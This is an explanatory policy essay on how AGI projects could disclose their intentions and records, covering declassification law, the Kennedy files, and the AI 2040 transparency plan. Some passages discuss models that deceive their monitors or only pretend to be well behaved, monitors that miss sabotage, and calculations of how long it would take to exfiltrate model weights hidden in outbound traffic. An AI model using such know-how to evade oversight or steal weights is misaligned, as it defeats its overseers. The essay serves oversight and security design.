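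Companies can withdraw public promises, as Google did in February 2025. Its 2018 AI principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight and to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, wrote with a colleague that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. Google published the change, so outsiders could at least compare the two versions.

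None of these documents names a person or body that would have to approve the use of a decisive capability. The White House accord of September 2026 covers companies' internal controls and doesn't settle that question either.

### Why intentions are hard to check

Testers can check a capability by running the model again to see whether it still breaks into the same network, but they can't check an intention this way because it concerns a choice that someone has yet to make. The people in charge may change their minds or be replaced. A project that plans to share its technology can also behave for years exactly like one that plans to dominate its rivals. Outsiders therefore have to look for arrangements that would make breaking a promise difficult or conspicuous.

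Published model specifications are one way for AI developers to state their intentions in public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out using its models for mass surveillance or persecution, among other severe harms. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can test this commitment by sending the public model thousands of requests for help with a coup and counting the refusals.

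The results show how well the company trained that model, but they are weaker evidence of what the company intends, because it could train another model with different rules. Anthropic acknowledges that its constitution does not cover some models built for specialised uses. A project should therefore list every model it uses internally and the specification for each. If part of a specification had to stay secret, the project could publish a hash of that part, as Anthropic does with software flaws, so that inspectors could later confirm that it had not changed.

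A promise is harder to break if breaking it requires authorisation from people who are independent of one another. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the project's board to approve a model before staff began using it internally. The president could halt training without anyone else's agreement, and ideally any member of the technical staff could order a short halt. These rules would make the project easy to stop and hard to advance, whereas the American president can order a nuclear strike alone. But the board's vote is a check only if the computers prevent the model from running without it. Otherwise, outsiders must still rely on any administrator who can switch the model on.

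Usage logs record who asked a model to do what. Inspectors can read them to check whether the project has kept its promise, but they may miss a violation. Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them help to prepare a forbidden cyberattack. An inspector who reads 10,000 requests chosen at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the 100. Inspectors therefore also need to search the logs for suspicious activity, and to check that nobody has deleted entries. They must do this while the model is running, because finding proof after a successful coup would be too late to help.

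A project could divide its declarations among the tiers like this:

| Question | Public | Members and overseers, in confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against whom? | A promise not to attack first, and whom it protects | Plans for responding to attacks and threats | Logs of military and hacking uses |
| What would it never do? | The full list of forbidden uses | Specifications for specialised models | Tests of every model in use |
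| Who must authorise use? | The offices involved and the number of votes | The names of key-holders and the technical controls | Drills in which an unauthorised request should fail |
| Who benefits? | The formula | Detailed accounts | An outside audit |

Congress's 60-day rule would be a useful addition, with a shorter notice period if AI were advancing quickly. The project would have to tell legislators before changing any confidential plan, so they could see if the plans no longer matched the public promise.

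### The case for staying vague

A government might still have good reasons to declare less. If it published exactly what would provoke a response, a rival could do everything short of that. If it named the countries it might act against, they could unite against it or attack its data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a nuclear-armed adversary might threaten military action, including nuclear strikes, once it believed the project was close to a decisive advantage. The project also can't know years in advance what its systems will be able to do. A promise never to enter another country's networks could stop it from disabling a stolen copy of its model there.

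These are good reasons to keep response plans vague, but they don't justify silence about whether the project means to dominate its rivals. Nuclear ambiguity is tolerable partly because the other side can retaliate. Colby acknowledged in August that neither the United States nor China could absolutely dominate the other, since both have nuclear weapons. A decisive AI capability would remove that protection. Although ambiguity makes a nuclear rival cautious, here it could lead to reckless action, because a rival that didn't know the project's intentions would have to consider acting before the capability was ready.

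A government can limit this danger by promising not to attack first while leaving open how it would respond to an attack. It could also include a narrow exception for recovering or disabling stolen models, and require the members' approval for each use. Rivals might still doubt the promise, but they would have more reason to believe it if the allies holding the shutdown switches could see the logs and had publicly promised to use the switches if the project broke the promise.

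## Releasing records after a delay: automatic declassification

A plan that an AGI project must keep secret today may be harmless to publish in a few years. The United States applies this idea to old national security records through automatic declassification, which ends a record's classified status after a set time unless someone acts to extend it. President Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, issued new appeal procedures under them, as its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains.

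### The 25-year rule and its exemptions

An official who classifies information must set a date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official cannot identify a suitable one, the information stays classified for ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive subjects. Any record of permanent historical value loses its classification on 31 December of the year in which it turns 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". For example, a memo from September 2001 will be declassified at the end of 2026.

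Under the 25-year rule, a document is declassified unless an official acts to keep it secret, whereas an old document that a historian requests stays secret until an official releases it. The order also limits how long agencies can delay the release of each other's files. If the National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, asks an agency about its information in another agency's record, that information loses its protection unless the agency answers within a year.

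An agency head can exempt specific information if its release would clearly do one of the following:

- expose an intelligence source or weaken an intelligence method
- help someone to make or use weapons of mass destruction
- harm American code systems
- impair the use of advanced technology in an American weapon
- reveal war plans still in effect
- seriously harm foreign relations
- make it harder to protect the president and certain other people
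- reveal current weaknesses in important installations, or seriously harm emergency plans
- break a law or treaty that forbids release at 25 years

An agency that wants to delay release must apply at least a year in advance, give its reasons and propose a later date or event. Most exempt records are declassified at 50 years. The standing exceptions are the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, though agencies can ask to add other information in extraordinary cases. Even these records are declassified at 75 years unless an appeals panel formally approves a further delay. Under the order, nothing may stay classified indefinitely, but there is no final limit on the delays the panel can approve.

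### The ban on hiding wrongdoing, and the appeals panel

Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. This rule is hard to enforce because it depends on proving an official's motive. A cable about an unlawful interrogation may also name an informant, so an official who wants to hide the interrogation can cite the need to protect the informant.

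Government staff with access to a secret can challenge its classification, and the order forbids punishing them for it. They made 721 formal challenges in the 2017 fiscal year, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). Officials made 49 million decisions that year to carry existing classifications over into new documents, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

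Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), they can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel if the agency issues a final refusal or doesn't give a first answer within a year. The panel's members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the director of national intelligence and the national security advisor. The CIA can join for cases about its own information. The panel can overrule any agency, and only the president can reverse its decisions.

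According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the panel decided 14 appeals that year, covering 33 documents. It declassified 20 of the documents in full and six in part. It released in full a set of papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had withheld entirely. These results show that the panel is willing to overrule agencies. They don't show that agencies are usually wrong, because people probably appeal against the refusals that look weakest.

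The panel is very slow, though, and had about 1,200 appeals waiting. It closed another 44 without a ruling that year and received 34 new ones, so the queue shrank by 24. At that rate it would take 50 years to clear. More than half of the cases are there because an agency missed a deadline. Under the August 2026 procedures, the panel can vote to send such cases back and will look for rulings that settle several appeals at once.

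### Why nuclear secrets have no release date

The 25-year rule doesn't apply to Restricted Data, the nuclear secrets that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers. A president can't override an Act of Congress with an executive order, and Obama's order leaves these secrets to the Act. Information about designing a nuclear weapon is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without an official classifying it. It stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk.

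Treating this information differently makes sense because a bomb design from 1950 could still help a country that has no bomb, while a war plan from that year is mostly of interest to historians.

The exception also slows the release of other records. Automatic declassification was meant to work without review, but it often needs a lot of review because in 1998 Congress required agencies to check old files page by page for stray nuclear secrets, unless a file was highly unlikely to contain any.

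### Pages released and pages waiting

President Clinton introduced automatic declassification in 1995. Agencies declassified 204 million pages in fiscal year 1997, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *1997 Annual Report*, but far fewer in later years. The figures below come from infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016), the National Archives and Unredacted.

| Fiscal year | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified |
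|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 87.2 million | 36.8 million (42%) |
| 2016 | 102.2 million | 43.9 million (43%) |
| 2017 | 83.8 million | About 46 million (55%) |

The supervising office left these counts out of its 2018 report. Page counts can also mislead, since a million pages of ship maintenance records may reveal less than one memo to the president. In *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013), David complained that agencies had released relatively few high-level records, and that later presidents had postponed Clinton's deadlines and added grounds for exemption.

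A page may wait years for archivists to process it, even after review. The National Declassification Center began work in 2010 with a backlog of roughly 400 million pages and orders to clear it by December 2013. After 18 months it had finished less than 5%, although it had released 92% of what it had reviewed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. By June 2013 the center had completed just over 118 million pages, about a third of a backlog later counted at 357 million, according to *New From NARA* (Price, 2013).

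### The Kennedy assassination records

Congress can also set its own timetable, as it did for records of President Kennedy's assassination. Oliver Stone's film *JFK* (1991) ended with a notice that a House committee's files would stay closed until 2029. In 1992 Congress passed the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act, which required agencies to send their records on the assassination to the National Archives.

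The Act presumed immediate release. An agency could postpone it only by giving clear and convincing evidence of a specific harm, such as danger to a living informant, that outweighed the public interest. Every record had to be public in full by 26 October 2017 unless the president certified that release would cause an identifiable harm serious enough to justify more delay.

A board of five outsiders, most of them historians, judged the agencies' evidence. Only the president could overrule it on executive branch records. According to its final report, the board voted on more than 27,000 documents that agencies had censored. Agencies agreed to release another 33,000 without a vote, largely because by then they could predict how the board would rule.

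Agencies had been able to release these papers for decades, but they had little reason to, and nobody outside could force them. The board also questioned the autopsy doctors under oath, tracked down papers in private hands and had agencies declare under penalty of perjury that they had searched properly. It interpreted "assassination record" broadly, which led to the release of 1962 military papers that proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba.

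However, the board closed in September 1998, 19 years before the final deadline, so no independent body remained to judge the last requests for delay. In October 2017 President Trump released about 2,900 records and gave the agencies six more months to review the rest. The following April he released about 19,000, most still partly redacted, and moved the deadline to 2021. President Biden postponed it again, at first because of the pandemic, and released more than 13,000 records in December 2022. In June 2023 he made what he called his final certification. It left the remaining redactions to agency plans that would release the text after certain events, such as a person's death.

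Trump ordered the full release of the Kennedy assassination records in January 2025, and from 18 March the National Archives put more than 60,000 pages online. The pages added details about CIA operations, but nothing in them overturned the official finding that Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy. The agencies weren't ready, despite having known the deadline for 25 years, and in its hurry the government also published the Social Security numbers of living people.

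Congress used a weaker law for records about the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), it told the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the attacks, which left the judgement to intelligence officials. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) says that two important sets of records were still classified in May 2026, against the stated wishes of the 9/11 Commission, which created them. One is a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda before the attacks.

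### What an AGI project should keep

Obama's order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Most of a private company's training records would fall outside it. Even inside government, the 25-year rule applies only to records of permanent historical value, and others can stay secret until the agency destroys them on schedule. A law on AGI projects would therefore have to declare certain records permanent before anyone created them.

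| Record | What to keep | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Training decisions | The options, forecasts and reasons, and who approved the run | After a year, without the methods |
| Test results | Every result and setup, including abandoned tests, and samples of the model's answers | Main results within weeks, and details once they no longer help attackers |
| Dissents | The objection in its author's words, and the reply | After a year, with the name removed if the author wishes |
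| Authorisations | Who allowed each internal or military use, with votes and exceptions | After a year, apart from operations still under way |
| Uses | Logs of who asked the model to do what | Summaries after a year, with full logs for inspectors only |

Dissents are the records a project is most likely to lose, because an engineer may object in a meeting without anyone writing it down. Written dissents can later show whether leaders knew about a risk. Publishing them after a year might make staff more cautious about what they write, so dissenters should be able to stay anonymous.

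Some existing rules and commitments preserve AI records, but none sets a date for releasing them to the public. California's five-year rule covers redacted documents, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to keep their model documentation for ten years. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of later models in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. Old weights are valuable evidence because investigators could use them to repeat a disputed test, but they are also a target for theft.

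### How much a delay costs

Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months. After a delay of *d* months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(*d*/4). For a model that could do two-hour tasks when the project wrote the record, the delay has these effects:

| Delay | Growth | Task length of the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 2.5 hours |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 3.3 hours |
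| 6 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 hours, or two working days |
| 2 years | 64 times | 128 hours, or about three working weeks |

A warning released after a year describes a model that can do an eighth of what its successors can. It has probably lost most of its value by then, because governments and companies have had no chance to prepare for the models that came in between. It may still have some value. For example, if the project's monitors missed a model's deception and the project still uses them, the old record is also a warning about the new model.

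The record's value for holding people to account lasts longer. A year later, voters and legislators can still ask who approved a dangerous training run and whether anyone objected. But this value also declines, because prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, and a president may leave office within four. After 25 years, a record is useful mainly to historians. If an AGI project simply adopted the 25-year rule, the public would get an accurate history too late to hold almost anyone accountable.

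### Date, event or review

A fixed release date is as easy to enforce for old records as for new reports, and staff can prepare for it from the start. But the date stays the same whatever happens in the meantime. A year may be far too long to withhold a test result and too short to withhold the details of a weakness that nobody has managed to fix.

Tying release to an event can fit the reason for secrecy better than a fixed date. If a project withholds a description of its monitors because attackers could use it, the secrecy can end when the project replaces them. The release of a successor model could be another trigger. Charnock and colleagues propose only a short delay before a company reveals which public model an internal one is related to. But the project controls these events. It can keep the old monitors, cancel the successor or give it a name that makes it look unrelated. A rule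 should therefore require release at the event or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

Review by people is the most careful method, and it could have kept the Social Security numbers out of the Kennedy release. It has also left a backlog of 1,200 appeals, and an AGI project's logs would be far too long for people to read in full. The State Department has used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. A project could do the same, but it shouldn't let a model decide which records of its own misconduct the public can see.

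It is probably best to release records by default after a year and have an independent board hear requests for more time. The project would have to justify each extension, which would expire after a fixed period. If the project didn't request an extension, or the board didn't rule on the request, the record would be released. The board must also stay in place until the last deadline has passed, which the board that reviewed the Kennedy assassination records did not.

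### Missing records and lasting secrets

Delayed release works only if the records survive until the release date. In January 1995, while the Kennedy board was working, the Secret Service destroyed reports on its protection of Kennedy during some of his trips in autumn 1963, even though the Act already prohibited destroying assassination records. An AGI project could lose evidence more easily, since computers routinely overwrite logs and delete messages. It could publish a hash of each important record on the day the record was made, as Anthropic does with software flaws. But a hash only shows that a record existed and can't be used to recover it, so an outside archive should also hold an encrypted copy, with the key divided among several holders.

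A project could also try to exempt every record by claiming that each one reveals something about its training methods, which might fit several of the order's nine categories. To limit this, projects could copy the order's rule that officials whose document is mostly unclassified should put the classified part in a separate addendum whenever practicable. An engineer objecting to a training run could put the technical details in an addendum, so that the project could publish the objection without them.

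Some methods will stay dangerous, as bomb designs have. Old AI methods usually become less sensitive when other developers discover them, but cheaper computing makes them more sensitive, because a criminal group may be able to afford a training run in ten years that only a government can afford today. A board should ask whether a method is already public and what it would now cost to use. It should be able to keep a few methods secret for a long time, but it should still publish the decision to use them.

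In an international project, partners could also block release. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, and it exempts from automatic declassification any records that a treaty bars one country from declassifying alone. The United States needed British consent even for the Smyth Report. If the founding treaty of an AGI project didn't cover old records, any member with something to hide might be able to keep them closed, so the members should agree on release dates before any of them has a reason to block release.

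## Publishing nearly everything: the AI 2040 proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, and proposed capability notices with Dean Ball. He wants an AGI project to be open by default and keep only a few secrets, whereas declassification rules make secrecy the default and set when it should end. His argument is a serious challenge to narrow tiers because he thinks they would be dangerous even if the people in the top tier meant well.

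### The case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo made the argument in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after its staff got the model, but the first signs of the model's abilities had appeared earlier, during training. Kokotajlo expected future projects to stay quiet for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown, and because a project that used AI for its research would have fewer people who could leak.

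In such a project, a few dozen people would have to make the newest models trustworthy and work out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and chosen officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They might also have to decide whether a model should side with the company or the government in a dispute, whether a well-behaved model was only pretending, or whether to retrain a model so that people could follow its reasoning, which would take time and money and make the model less capable. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman system with the wrong goals, run by people who believed it was safe.

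If they succeeded in making the system safe, they would have enormous power. They could order it to help them take over the government. They might also give in to smaller temptations, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo expected even leaders with bad motives to tell the president about the project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is speculation, but officials did use their secret briefings on surveillance after 2001 to claim that Congress had agreed to it. Telling one powerful recipient about a project can therefore make it less accountable to everyone else.

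### Safety cases that anyone can criticise

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a race that somebody would win by neglecting safety. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard anyway. He also thinks he was wrong to treat openness as a choice between publishing the weights and publishing nothing, and to trust so much in good people reaching AGI first.

His 2025 proposals are meant to inform outsiders without giving criminals the model weights. Chief executives would promise not to build AGI in secret. Once its models reached certain test scores, a company would publish its best internal results on all the important capabilities. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Its employees could criticise the case in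 public without asking permission.

If 30 people inside a company worked on these questions, 10,000 outsiders would be more than 300 times as many. Few outsiders would work full time, and Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. But outsiders could test claims that insiders had accepted too easily. Suppose a safety case relied on a monitor that caught 99% of attempted sabotage in the company's own tests. Researchers with access to the models could invent new kinds of sabotage and publish how many the monitor missed. The company could give them the monitor's design in confidence if publishing it would help attackers.

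A METR employee, writing in Planned Obsolescence, describes how limited access made it harder to assess the risks of AI companies' models. For METR's report on those risks, staff had to show in advance how each question related to the danger of losing control of AI. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but they couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when other experts saw the material, they raised many points the group had not considered. METR would benefit from wider access, so its staff aren't neutral, but this is first-hand evidence that a narrow tier of reviewers can miss things.

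### Four regimes for a deal with China

The group turned this argument into a much larger plan in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and offers the story as a recommendation, not as a prediction.

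In the story, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They trace nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips.

Kokotajlo's group thinks any disclosure regime for this deal must let each government check the other without trusting it, protect the weights from foreign intelligence services, and let consumers keep using the best models. The group considers four regimes.

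| Regime | Who sees the research | What leaves the research centres | Methods leaked (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone, almost immediately | Nearly everything except weights, much of the training data and a few other secrets | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors on site | Redacted reports, weights for the centres that serve customers, and the researchers when they go home | 47% |
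| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages | Weights for the centres that serve customers | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Nothing new | No estimate |

The fourth regime is part of a separate plan for a long pause. Inspectors would still have to count computers and check how they were being used, but wouldn't need to see anyone's algorithms.

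The percentages are guesses, made by people who admit they aren't security experts, at how much progress in methods would reach outsiders. Even total transparency would not spread everything, because some progress comes from huge datasets that are hard to copy. The guesses also leave out how long the leaks would take. A method that leaks after two years might count the same as one that leaks overnight, although the delay could matter a lot to a rival.

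Still, the guesses help explain why the group prefers total transparency. Under filtered transparency, nearly half the methods would leak anyway because researchers remember what they have learned, and most outside experts still couldn't examine the safety cases properly. Algorithmic security would stop more leaks, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors locked inside.

The group also considered sharing the research with a wider circle of academics and rival companies, without publishing it. Companies have good reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but they may all oppose a rule that would bind the whole industry. Governments would also have to choose the right academics. The group recommends publication mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret foreign projects.

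### Three databases and one narrow exit

Under total research transparency, companies would still own their data centres. Inference centres would run approved models for customers, while research centres would train new models and run experiments. Each research centre would sort its information into three databases.

The opaque internal database would hold model weights, activations (the numbers a model produces while it works), some datasets and some training settings. Nobody, including the company's own researchers, could read it. The transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, instructions to the models and the models' written reasoning. Only people on site could read it directly. The public database would record all information that entered or left the centre, including what researchers asked for and received.

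An outsider could buy computing time in the centre, run experiments on half-trained models, or have an AI search the internal records and write a short report. The results would leave through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second. People would bid for space on it, and everything sent out would be free for anyone to read.

A company could abuse the auction to keep an embarrassing record inside, by outbidding everyone else and filling the connection with dull data. This would be expensive, because a short report needs so little space that the company would have to buy nearly all the capacity to block it, but the rules should probably still reserve some capacity for public-interest requests.

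### How long it would take to steal a model

The limit relies on methods taking up far less data than weights. At one megabyte a second, a 60-kilobyte research paper would transfer in less than a tenth of a second. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. Anthropic already uses upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg.

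Take a model with a trillion weights, and suppose that each takes up two bytes. The file is two terabytes:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Alexander writes that sending the weights out over the network would take decades. At the full rate, however, it would take 20 years only if the file were about 300 times larger. A thief who accepted a less precise copy, with half a byte per weight, would need less than six days.

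His figure makes more sense if the thief has to hide the weights inside ordinary traffic. Stealing the two-terabyte file would take about 21 years if inspectors noticed anything above 0.3% of the traffic, but less than eight months if they missed a thief using 10%. The checks on outgoing data therefore matter at least as much as the speed limit. One commenter on the plan pointed out that it gave no estimate of how much data a cheat could hide this way, and asked for one.

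Publishing the traffic would let thousands of people search it for hidden data, but a spy could also download it without leaving a record of a purchase.

The upload limit also doesn't stop weights from leaving by other routes. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so guards would have to search people as they left, as the plan envisages. Weights must also travel to the inference centres over a much faster channel, which needs protection too. Each inference centre must then guard its own copy and check that only genuine answers from the model get out. A competitor could still collect those answers and use them to train an imitation.

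Security good enough to stop a determined government may not exist yet. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) described a task force of about 40 people trying to make Security Level 5, the highest level, possible for American AI companies within three years. The group considers that level extremely difficult to achieve for methods, which people can memorise, but thinks the weights will probably need strong protection once models match top human experts.

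### Objections from inside and outside

AI 2040 acknowledges that total transparency could discourage useful safety research. A company that couldn't hide the results might avoid testing whether its models deceive people, and do research that made it look good instead. Charnock and colleagues saw the same problem in much narrower reporting. It may be less serious under AI 2040, because an academic could buy computing time and run the embarrassing test, although the company's staff would often know better where to look.

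AI 2040 also predicts opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. A company whose main advantage is a secret method would lose that advantage, and the United States would give up part of its lead over China. The METR employee likes total transparency but expects something weaker, based on outside auditors.

Other critics worry that a government can't recall a method once it is published, whereas it can relax a secrecy rule later. Commenters on the plan fear that people could use published methods to make existing open models dangerous. If the deal with China collapsed, dozens of laboratories, rather than one or two, might be able to build superintelligence.

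One commenter proposed nearly the opposite of publishing everything. American and Chinese researchers would work in each other's laboratories, but only people with security clearances could learn advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime. This might slow research considerably, since AI has often advanced through ideas that researchers shared freely. But someone replied that both governments would then know any extremely efficient method, and each could use it in secret. Defenders of the plan also objected that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases.

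Governments might also be slow to act on what companies publish. In one commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a new training dataset but leaves out details needed to reproduce the result. American officials receive complaints about the paper, along with others about biased models and harm to fish. By the time they act, European and American companies have copied the technique. Direct access to the logs should make the missing details easier to find, but it wouldn't give a small agency more time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly criticises the plan for lacking a procedure to settle disputes before one country threatens to destroy the other's data centres.

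The effect on rivals is the hardest drawback to estimate. Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to learn most of what matters anyway, and his group hopes that companies will spend less on new methods if competitors can copy them at once. RAND, an American think tank, warns that stolen methods could save an adversary years, and considers protecting them "not intractable". The plan relies on controlling the chips needed to use the methods. In one version of the story, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 0.25% of a world total of 200 million. Alexander reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty about secret projects, and a co-author of the plan reportedly conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in research must come from regulation, not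 transparency. The case for publishing methods therefore depends heavily on the chip controls, because without them a rival could use the published methods at full scale.

### The tiers that remain

Even total research transparency gives people different levels of access. Nobody may look inside the opaque database. Staff and on-site auditors can read the transparent internal database, and people with money can buy experiments and answers. Everyone else can read what has already been published. Kolt and colleagues would have shared training methods only with government, whereas Kokotajlo's group would release them to everyone almost immediately. Both would keep the model weights secret.

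Under the plan, users' privacy would also depend on what they use AI for and how advanced the model is. AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research centres, under the strictest controls. Inference centres would keep logs of AI that builds robots or works on dangerous biology, and guards would carry those logs to safety researchers. Someone asking a chatbot for legal advice would have much more privacy, and models behind the frontier could run without recording conversations.

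Publishing research doesn't necessarily reveal what a government plans to do with it. Outsiders could follow every step of a model's training and check it for secret loyalties, and still not know whether an army planned to use the finished model in a cyberattack. Members and legislators would need separate reports on those plans.

Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals are less ambitious and easier to adopt. A company could publish its safety case and give thousands of researchers monitored access to its internal models without waiting for a treaty or publishing its training methods.
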